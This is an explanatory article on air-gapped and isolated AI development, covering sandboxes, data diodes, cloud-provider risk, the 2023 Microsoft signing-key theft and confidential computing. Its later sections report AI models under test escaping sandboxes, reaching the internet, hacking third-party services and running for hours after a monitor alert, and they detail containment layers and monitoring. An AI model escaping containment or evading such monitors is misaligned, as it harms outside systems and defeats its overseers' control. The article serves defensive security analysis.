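# Air-gapped development of advanced AI

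## What an air gap is and what it is meant to prevent

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world, so that data gets in or out only when a person carries it. Intelligence agencies use air gaps to protect secret files, some nuclear plants to protect control systems, and holders of important cryptographic keys to protect those keys. More recently, some researchers, governments and companies have argued for building or running frontier AI models on isolated machines. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses "frontier" for models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time.

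Much of the argument concerns a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. A newer worry is that a model in training or under test may get onto the internet and do things there that nobody asked for.

Current practice is far from an air gap. Most frontier developers train and serve their models on machines rented from cloud providers, the companies that own the data centres. Most of what people call "offline" AI development is network isolation, which means blocking a system's outside connections by configuration or filtering, while the physical links may remain.

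*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) strictly defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk across a room from computer A to computer B. An air gap therefore ensures that data crosses only when a person moves it, but large amounts of data can still cross, including corrupted files.

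Many people use the term more loosely. The definition in TechTarget's *air gapping* includes "logical" separation, which relies on encryption and access rules. In *logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the air gap is the place where a responsible person reviews what leaves a system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft design for a developer that expects attack by the most capable states, calls its network air-gapped although encrypted links may join its sites in different cities. Because usage varies, it is worth checking what physical connections an "air-gapped" system has and what they carry.

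### Degrees of isolation

The weakest form of isolation is a sandbox, a restricted software environment meant to limit what a program or AI model can reach. The machine running it stays online. For example, a model being trained to repair software has to run code that nobody has checked, so the developer runs that code inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one) that holds a copy of the project and little else.

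Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek does this on a large scale. One unit of about 160 servers handles some 3 million sandboxes a day, and the training software sets network permissions for each task. If a task needs PyPI, a public store of Python packages, but not NPM, the JavaScript equivalent, a filter passes traffic to PyPI and drops traffic to NPM. All of these barriers are software, so a flaw in the software can open them. Containers are more exposed than virtual machines because they share the server's kernel, the core of its operating system, while each virtual machine runs its own.

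A developer can also block internet access at the edge of the whole cluster, so that a program that escapes its sandbox still cannot get online. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls of this kind, designed so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. Any connection left open for a supporting service can weaken the block. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that the company's own testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services.

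A separate network with its own machines, which exchanges data with the outside only at a few guarded points, is stricter still. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, outside data stays in a staging area until it passes automated checks and human review.

A data diode is one device for a guarded point. It is hardware that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, a vendor's explanation, describes the usual construction as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so neither a settings change nor malware can reverse the link. A firewall, by contrast, is software that filters traffic, and an attacker who takes control of it can change what it lets through.

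The drawback is that ordinary internet traffic does not work across a diode. When one computer sends a file to another over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, the receiver sends back acknowledgements, and the sender resends whatever went missing. The diode blocks these acknowledgements. Waterfall Security's *Data Diode and Unidirectional Gateways*, also from a vendor, explains that a bare diode can therefore carry only protocols that expect no reply, which makes it hard to fit into a normal network.

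The remedy is to add software on both sides. On the sending side, a program accepts the data in place of the distant server. On the receiving side, another program rebuilds a copy of the database for users to query. NIST's *Data Diode* treats "unidirectional gateway" as another name for a data diode, but NIST's *unidirectional gateway* reserves the term for one-way hardware combined with such software.

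What a diode protects against depends on which way it points. A power plant can point it outward so that engineers elsewhere can see the readings but nobody can send a command back, though secrets can still leave. A secret network can point it inward to take in updates while releasing nothing, though bad data can still enter. A network with a diode is not air-gapped in Shirey's sense, because the link is physical and the transfer is automatic.

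The most isolated systems receive outside data only on hand-carried media. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how this works for a version of Google's cloud software that customers install in isolated buildings. Someone downloads the software on a connected machine, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, carries the drive in and uploads the files. Staff then compare a checksum, a short value computed from the file, with the value that Google gives. A mismatch means that the file changed along the way, but a match doesn't show that the file is safe, because the check can't detect anything harmful that was in the file before Google computed the checksum.

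### Three questions to ask of any system

"Isolated" can describe quite different things about the same machines, so it is better to ask separately:

- Can the model reach the internet?
- Can outsiders reach the machines?
- Who operates the hardware?

Who runs a computing system does not determine whether it is connected to outside networks. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a Top Secret region that has no connection to the public internet. AWS says that this region, which dates from 2014, was the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. DeepSeek runs its own sandbox platform, but its sandboxes may reach external networks. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek keeps the sandboxes apart from the GPU servers that run the training (GPUs are the chips that do the bulk of AI computation). A single gateway is the only permitted path between those servers and the sandboxes.

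More than one company can be involved in operating an air-gapped system. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation* states that its air-gapped cloud never needs a connection to Google and that the customer or a trusted partner can host it. In the Luxembourg installation described in Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a customer is cut off from the internet but still has to trust three companies: Google, which supplies the hardware and software; LuxConnect, which provides the data centre; and Telindus, which installs, updates and controls the system.

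Outsiders can have access to a model without the model having access to the internet. AWS's *Newsletter issue 04* (2026) announced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's cloud for US government customers, who send the model requests over a network. To use a tool, the model returns a request that the customer's own application can carry out or refuse. The model's own access therefore depends on what each customer builds around it.

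### What each stage of building a model needs from outside

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large stored dataset. Collecting the data requires the internet, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, but the training run itself only reads from storage. RAND reports a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used more than 10 terabytes of training data. Ten terabytes fits on one of the 15-terabyte drives that DeepSeek puts in its storage servers, twenty to a server. Newer datasets are larger, and video takes up far more space than text, but a developer can still load the data once and then work offline.

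Reinforcement learning (RL) training is harder to cut off from the internet. The model attempts tasks, often with tools, and the training process rewards success. In the loop Huang and colleagues describe, the model reads files and runs commands in a sandbox, a grader scores the attempt (for example, by whether the software's tests pass), and the training program adjusts the weights. The model needs to install packages when learning to program and search the web when learning to do research.

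A stored copy of web pages can replace the live web during training. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved about 32 million web pages, built a local search engine over them and ran the whole RL stage of a small model's training on this copy. The model made 73.2 million tool calls. They estimate that commercial search and browsing services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for the same calls, and the local tools answered at least ten times faster. Making the copy required the live web, because a search engine fetched related pages for each practice question, but the developer's own software can do this before training starts.

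The trained model scored 71.3% on GAIA, a test whose questions require searching and several steps of reasoning. A model of the same size that another group trained on the live internet scored 63.9%. The two models also differed in training data and method, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference in scores came from training offline.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to a fair test by comparing training on simulated search results with training on a live search engine. On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering many facts from the web, the agent trained with simulated search scored 50.3% and the one trained with live search scored 45.6%. The designers deliberately left detail out of the simulated results, and the agent trained on them went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4, while the agent trained with live search dropped to 1.5. The designers wanted the extra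 reading, but a model could learn unintended quirks of a simulation in the same way.

The LiteResearcher model is tiny by frontier standards, but a frontier developer has come to a similar view. OpenAI moved its frontier training off the live internet in October 2026 and gave its models stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's position that training and "most evaluation" do not need live access.

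The case for a real internet connection is stronger for some evaluation, the stage where testers measure what a model can do. Qu and colleagues trained their model offline but tested it with online search. The stakes are higher in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI recounts that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in one set of tests so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration mistake let the models onto the public internet. Testers may underrate a model that has no connection, but if they give it one, they are relying on it to behave well towards real systems.

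Serving users is the stage least compatible with isolation. RAND points out that commercial customers expect a model to be available online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. The exception is a model whose users are inside the same isolated network, as they could be at an intelligence agency or at a developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

### Four dangers, and what isolation does about each

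The danger of weight theft first drew security researchers to the subject, mostly because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can remove any restrictions the developer placed on its use. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

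A sandbox does little to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief may only need an employee's stolen password and not have to go through the model's code. Blocking outbound traffic at the perimeter helps more, since the weights have to leave by some route, and a copy is easier to notice in transit when it is terabytes in size. A separate network or an air gap removes the remote route, so the thief needs an insider, a break-in or compromised hardware. Those are harder to arrange, but well within the means of a state.

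In tampering, the harm travels inward. An attacker might plant text on public web pages so that a model trained on them misbehaves on cue, or slip malicious code into a package that the developer installs. An air gap stops the attacker from controlling the planted code over a network or receiving data from it. It does not keep the planted material out, because that material arrives on the same drives as everything else. Controlling the transfers helps, but only to a degree. Thiergart and colleagues require screening of all external data, but concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

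An air gap is also meant to prevent a model from acting outside its test environment. By OpenAI's account, this happened in July 2026, when several of its models under test exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered third parties' systems. Sandboxes are the first barrier against this and a blocked network perimeter is the second. Developers have reason to use both because a capable model may find a flaw in either. Physical separation is stronger still because there is no filter to defeat. Who owns the machines doesn't affect this risk, so a model on a rented cluster with no outside connection is better contained than one on the developer's own cluster with a connection for logging.

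The last danger is access by the company that runs the machines. Its technicians, or an intruder who has taken over their accounts, are already inside every barrier described so far, including an air gap that the provider itself operates. A developer can respond by running its own hardware. It can also rely on confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted or walled off from the operator of the machine that processes it. AWS makes a promise of this sort when it advertises "zero operator access" for the Claude service on its government cloud, but the customer then has to trust protections that the provider installed. Thiergart and colleagues add that the commercial threat models for today's AI chips exclude physical attacks, which the company that runs the building is best placed to carry out.

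## Trusting a cloud provider: the theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023

Anthropic is the best documented of the frontier developers that rent their machines, because it had to describe its suppliers to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its three main suppliers of computing power are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

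OpenAI shares some of these suppliers. The German investor site Aktiencheck puts OpenAI's total commitments to cloud and chip companies at more than $730 billion in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). The table below combines its figures with those for Anthropic in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Some amounts are minimums, others are ceilings, and the contracts run for different numbers of years, so the table shows who the suppliers are more reliably than how much each one provides.

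| Supplier | Promised by Anthropic | Promised by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | $138 billion |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | – |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | $250 billion |
| Oracle | – | about $300 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | – |
| CoreWeave | – | up to $22.4 billion |
| Cerebras | – | more than $20 billion |

Both companies also lease whole sites. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the largest of OpenAI's leases announced last summer. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in buildings dedicated to its use. The first building opened in 2026.

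Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explains that other companies, including Fluidstack, operate the Anthropic Direct sites on Anthropic's behalf. Investors own many of the buildings. Macquarie (2026), for example, announced a venture with the Singaporean fund GIC to develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic. It is therefore a bit misleading to describe Anthropic Direct as Anthropic building its own data centres, as people sometimes do. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start.

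Google, Meta and xAI own more of the computing infrastructure they use. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own data centres and rents some of that capacity to others, including Anthropic. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also rents machines to one of xAI's rivals. Meta builds its own data centres but has also signed contracts to rent capacity, including one with CoreWeave in 2025.

Using many suppliers protects a developer if one of them runs short of chips or raises its prices, but it probably makes the weights harder to secure. Each site that serves a model needs its own copy of the weights, so a model served from five companies' data centres exists in at least five places, and a thief only needs to get into one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both companies are looking for existing sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of them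 in the Nordic countries, to meet immediate demand from users.

### What a provider can do to a tenant

A developer can keep its weights encrypted on disk, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model, as OpenAI noted in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). This is why it matters what the cloud provider controls. On a rented server, the provider usually controls the host software, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can normally read the memory of each. A customer who rents whole servers avoids sharing them with other customers, but the provider typically still controls the firmware and the management network that its staff use to restart and repair machines.

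The provider also runs the system that controls who may log in. Its administrators can change permissions, and so can an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. Technicians who replace failed drives and chips could carry off a part that still holds data or attach a device to a running machine. In 2024, OpenAI wanted protection against all of these people and anyone who bribed them or stole their passwords.

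Governments can order a provider to hand over what it stores. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents, gives an example in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In June 2023 the US government served legal papers on an American company that was renting a server to a group of hackers, and the company gave investigators a copy of the server's entire disk. A developer with its own machines can also receive such an order, but it at least knows about the order and can contest it.

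The warnings about suppliers that journalists found in Anthropic's prospectus are mostly commercial. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make competing AI products, and Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) adds that the providers can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms. They may also learn about its computing needs without reading the memory of the machines it rents, because a provider knows how many chips a customer is using and could probably tell when a large training run begins. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

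Some of these rivals are also investors. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, so both would lose money if somebody stole Anthropic's model weights, its most valuable asset. That gives them a fairly strong reason to guard the weights, and there is no public sign that any provider has looked at a tenant's model. But executives' good intentions don't help much if a foreign intelligence service has already broken into the provider's network, as happened to Microsoft.

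### The stolen key

In May 2023 a group of hackers began reading customers' email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators tie it to the Chinese government. The hackers didn't need passwords because they had a Microsoft signing key and could forge login tokens.

When someone signs in, the provider's identity system checks who they are and issues a login token, a short piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Microsoft's mail service did not check whether the identity system had issued the token, so anyone with the key could make a working token for any user.

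Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service without properly updating the software that told them apart. The mail system therefore accepted business-account tokens signed with a consumer key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

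Storm-0558 used the stolen key selectively. The group got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing.

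The State Department discovered the intrusion only because it had paid for a premium licence. Microsoft gave only customers with that licence a log of who and what had opened each mailbox. State's analysts had used this log to write an alert for unusual access, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi. The alert went off on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before and the activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. It took ten days to work out that somebody was forging tokens with one of its own keys.

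Other victims could do much less for themselves. The Commerce Department heard about the break-in from Microsoft a week after State had found it. Commerce asked for logs of what the hackers had done, but Microsoft had never collected the detailed ones because Commerce did not have the premium licence. An AI developer that rents machines could likewise depend on its provider for any record of what happened in the infrastructure beneath its own systems, even if it monitors those systems very well.

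When the Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 theories, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer writes when its software fails. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft suspects that the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion by the same group, but has no direct evidence. In that intrusion, the group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, and searched for documents about login systems.

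The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It blamed Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys and its failure to notice the theft, and criticised the company for leaving its customers with a false explanation for six months.

The Board based much of its criticism on a comparison with other providers, which had stronger controls at the time. Google had rebuilt its login system after hackers from China broke into the company in 2009. Where possible, it now records each token it issues in a database, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon gives every user separate credentials and uses them to derive signing keys that can authorise only one specific action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys. A single stolen key would presumably have given access to far less under any of these designs.

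The case is therefore more an argument against Microsoft's practices in 2023 than against renting. Microsoft may have improved since then. Joyce (2024), writing in *Cyber Safety Review Board* as a member of the Board, credits the company with significant effort to improve its security. But in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a second group, which the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence, had been reading sensitive corporate email. The group also accessed some of Microsoft's source code.

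### Engineers in China

A provider's support staff can be a risk even without a break-in. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers gave instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered the commands. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

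Microsoft responded that the arrangement complied with government requirements and that its staff abroad had no direct access to customers' data. Within days it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud.

ProPublica described an opportunity for spying but did not report that anyone had used it. Several former officials told ProPublica they had never heard of the escorts, which should worry an AI developer. The Defense Department is a huge customer with strict rules about who may work on its systems. A developer that rents from half a dozen companies, each with its own contractors, is unlikely to know more than the department did about who services its machines.

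### The case for the cloud

Providers can afford far more security staff than an AI developer can. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total in September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. During the 2023 investigation, Microsoft assigned teams to each of its 46 theories, in addition to the specialists already tracking Storm-0558. Large providers also see attacks on many customers at once, so they can recognise a group's methods when the group attacks a new customer.

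Cloud providers can also fix flaws quickly. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June 2023, the hackers lost access to every affected customer's mail, and Microsoft saw them fall back on phishing almost immediately. When customers run the faulty software themselves, each one remains vulnerable until it installs the fix. However, as the Board also noted, providers do not always disclose the flaws they fix in their own systems. A customer therefore can't easily tell how often its provider has been vulnerable.

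Because so many customers depended on one provider, Microsoft could protect them all by revoking a single key, but the theft of that key had already exposed them. State hackers have good reason to spend years on a target like that, and Storm-0558 seems to have done so. Google linked Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2009 break-ins, which had also targeted login systems.

There is very little public evidence on whether a developer's own machines would be safer than a cloud provider's. Companies seldom publish enough about their break-ins to allow a comparison, and the flaws that OpenAI's testing agents found in the company's supporting services give some reason for doubt. Some threats would remain even if a developer kept everything in its own building. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions two that Anthropic described to investors: spies who apply for jobs under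 false identities, and employees who are pressured to share secrets.

The change in insiders is probably the main consideration when deciding whether to leave the cloud. A developer that leaves no longer has to trust the provider's administrators and technicians, but it has to trust the people who take over their work. It benefits from the change only if it chooses and monitors those people better than the provider did. Under an arrangement like Anthropic Direct, where a contractor operates the site, the developer may not hire them itself.

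### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which hides data from the operator of the machine, is an attempt to get around this choice. For an AI chip, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key, so that others can recognise a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software that it has loaded.
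3. The developer runs a key server somewhere the provider cannot control. Before this server releases anything, it asks the chip for proof, and the chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key. This step is attestation, proof of what code is running and on what hardware.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with that of the software the developer approved. If they match, it sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can read it.
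5. The chip decrypts the weights inside memory that the host software cannot read. It runs the model there and encrypts its output before passing it on.

If all of this works, the weights are unreadable in storage and on the way to the chip. An administrator who copies the server's memory gets only encrypted data, and so does someone who steals a drive.

In 2024 OpenAI called the technology for AI chips "nascent" and said it would take more investment to reach the speed and scale that large models need. It also expected flaws, because researchers had found vulnerabilities in the older versions for ordinary processors (CPUs). Chips have improved since then, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's CPU to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection may also gain access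 to the AI chip.

Physical attacks are a more basic problem for anyone renting hardware, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand them. Confidential computing today protects a developer mainly against the provider's software and remote staff, and much less against someone in the building with the right equipment.

Another, subtler limitation is that attestation proves only that the chip is running approved code, which can still be misused. Thiergart and colleagues describe attacks that combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to copy data out. They see two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the AI chip isolates its own memory and verifies the order of its tasks, so that nobody has to trust the CPU. The other is to permit only large, fixed blocks of computation that the developer has checked in advance, alone and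 in combination. The second approach is harder for the developer to engineer, but it does not require chips with new hardware protections, which take years to reach the market.

Confidential computing also would not have stopped Storm-0558. The hackers did not need to read a server's memory from the underlying host system, because the mail service accepted them as legitimate users and gave them access to the mail. Model weights could be stolen in a similar way if the developer's staff log in to the key server through the cloud provider's identity system. A thief with forged tokens could then pose as an engineer who is allowed to approve new software and approve a malicious program. Attestation would confirm that the chip was running that program.

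### From mailboxes to model weights

OpenAI explained in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that its research systems ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that logins depended on Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for businesses. A year earlier, applications that used Entra, including email, had accepted the wrong key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Storm-0558 could have used the key against other applications that trusted Microsoft's logins. Microsoft is confident that the group accessed only email, and nobody has shown that the key would have given access to OpenAI's storage. A stolen signing key is therefore a plausible way to reach model weights, though nobody is known to have used one this way.

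A forged token alone would not have been enough to steal the weights from OpenAI's system. Several people had to approve access to them, and the permission expired after a set period. These rules give limited protection against forgery, because a thief can pose as a researcher who already has permission. OpenAI also blocked outgoing traffic to any address not on an approved list. This barrier seems more useful here because it applies no matter who the user appears to be.

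Model weights are much larger than email, so their theft should be easier to spot unless the intruder has time to copy them slowly. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Copying one terabyte in six weeks takes a steady 2.2 megabits per second, less than many home connections can manage. On a busy cluster with no limit on outgoing data, that traffic might go unnoticed.

An air gap would have stopped this method, because the hackers used their tokens over the internet and could not have reached a login page on a disconnected network. Owning the machines would not have helped if the developer had kept using Microsoft's logins, as many companies with their own servers do. An air-gapped cloud, like those that providers run for governments, would also block this route, but the provider's staff would still work inside it.

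If Microsoft's leading theory is right, the way the key got out is less encouraging for isolation. The company kept its signing keys in a separate, secure environment. The theory is that operational errors let the key leave that environment and end up in a debugging system, where the hackers found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft's procedures at the time allowed staff to move crash data out this way. The company has never found proof that this happened. An air gap would not rule out the same mistake, because people still carry files across it.

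## OpenAI and Anthropic cut their models off from the live internet in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with their own models taking actions nobody had asked for on other people's websites and computers during training and testing. Both companies responded by cutting off part of their research from the live internet, so that models there could not send requests to real websites and services.

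### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Business Standard reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside a sandbox.

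OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI publicly described these steps and reported that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly because OpenAI wanted more evidence of how its models behaved before starting the large run.

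OpenAI slowed down partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might already be at that level. All work with Astra had to meet the strictest security requirements, and much of it stopped until staff could move it to more secure environments. Research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) moved first.

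Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August the company maintained its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Axios also pointed out that neither company was stopping entirely, though OpenAI had paused some of its work. Both were slowing some releases or giving new models to selected partners first.

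By September OpenAI was training its frontier models in an offline environment, with stored web pages in place of the live web. It paused frontier training again on 20 September because a model had found a way from this environment onto the internet, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI gave up training that model, the French technology site Clubic reports in *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, and resumed its other frontier RL training on 1 October.

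OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains the company's new arrangement. OpenAI had already tried offline training, and a model had got out, though several headlines presented offline training as a new decision. The post is better read as an account of how the company repaired its offline environment.

### A stored copy of the web

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI acknowledges that live access helps teach a model browsing and other web skills. But it also lets a misaligned agent affect systems that OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI now does all its frontier RL training in what it calls an "offline world". Like Qu and colleagues, it saved a vast number of web pages and built a search index over them. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), points out that the content can still come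 from the real web and only the connection is fake.

Engadget reports that the models can still use a browser, operate a computer and run code when a task requires it. Permissions set for each task determine which files, tools and services the model can access. Agents meant to work together can share specified resources but cannot contact agents outside their group.

Saved pages are enough for a model that only has to read. But OpenAI also trains models for agents such as its product Dots, which browses the web and uses apps for people. These agents have to fill in forms, change settings and place orders, and a saved order form does nothing when submitted. To practise these tasks offline, a model needs a working imitation of the site.

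WebArena, an independent research project that predates OpenAI's system, shows how developers can build such a system. It consists of a shopping site, a forum, a content management system and a platform for collaborative software development, plus tools such as a map and a wiki. Researchers can run all of it on their own machines. The sites have realistic data and working functions, so an agent's actions change them. WebArena grades the agent on the result, for example by checking the information it gives when asked to look up an order, or whether a suitable repository (a shared folder for a software project) exists on the site after it was asked to create one.

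OpenAI said in its October statement that models in its offline world can learn to use applications as well as to browse and search. The offline world presumably contains simulated sites of this kind alongside the saved pages.

### What a model may not learn from stored pages

OpenAI offers some organisations a version of ChatGPT that searches only pages the company has saved, and it warns them that coverage and freshness vary by site, language, region and type of content. That product is separate from the training environment, but any stored copy of the web is likely to have similar limits. A model trained on a patchy copy might learn to give up on questions too early, because searching longer never turned up the missing pages. It might also get less practice in languages with few saved pages.

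Stored pages also stay the same between visits, while on the live web prices change, shops run out of stock and news sites correct their stories. A model trained only on saved pages may be less likely to check how old a page is or to reload it before acting on it.

Interaction with websites is even harder to reproduce. Real sites have login screens, payment steps, limits on how often a visitor can send requests, and unplanned error messages. A simulated site has only the obstacles its designers thought of, so a model could become very good at using a dozen simulated shops and still get stuck at a real checkout.

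Offline training may also make models less safe. No person receives the forms that a model submits in a simulation, so the model could learn that submitting a form is a harmless way to find out what happens next, and then do the same after release, when the forms are real. Nobody has shown that offline training has this effect, and developers could design tasks that penalise careless submissions. But they would have to anticipate the problem, because a simulated site has no staff to complain about it.

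The comparisons by Qu and colleagues and in *Qwen-AgentWorld* are fairly reassuring about search, but they mostly tested whether an agent could find information. They are weaker evidence about agents that have to do things on websites, where a stored copy differs most from the original.

### The layers around the training cluster

OpenAI requires the limits on an agent's access to hold even when the agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. This is a more demanding standard than an ordinary company network has to meet, because the threat there is mostly staff who make mistakes and a few who are dishonest.

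For Linux, the operating system on most servers, 凤凰网 describes three barriers between a model's code and the internet:

1. The code runs in a container that shows it only the files and programs its task requires.
2. The container sits inside a lightweight virtual machine, so code that escapes the container still doesn't control the physical server.
3. Firewalls and the cloud's own connection rules restrict the traffic that can leave the server. A permission system decides which cloud services each account may use.

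The outer barrier has to hold even against a model that has taken over a whole server, and should also keep that model out of other internal systems. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says the outer perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet.

OpenAI had kept some outside connections for supporting services, so that description is a little too strong. When the company published its October post, a user of the technology forum Hacker News asked why it didn't simply unplug the network cable. OpenAI says it cannot yet do without metrics, logging and authentication. Clubic adds that OpenAI's researchers still direct their experiments remotely. After its own tests revealed flaws in the supporting services, OpenAI patched software, tightened the network rules and informed the vendors.

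In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer responded to calls for the company to just unplug its models or put them in a sandbox. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports the engineer's view that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but still tractable. The September incident supports at least the first point, because a model got out even though OpenAI had been working on its defences for two months.

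### Why OpenAI does not rely on monitoring alone

OpenAI also monitors its models, and in principle it could have relied on close monitoring and left the internet connected. The system it described in August starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

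OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at once. The teams are then supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Clubic, citing OpenAI's incident report, writes that in September staff received a top-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the model got its first reply from outside. A reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the model carried on for nearly two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

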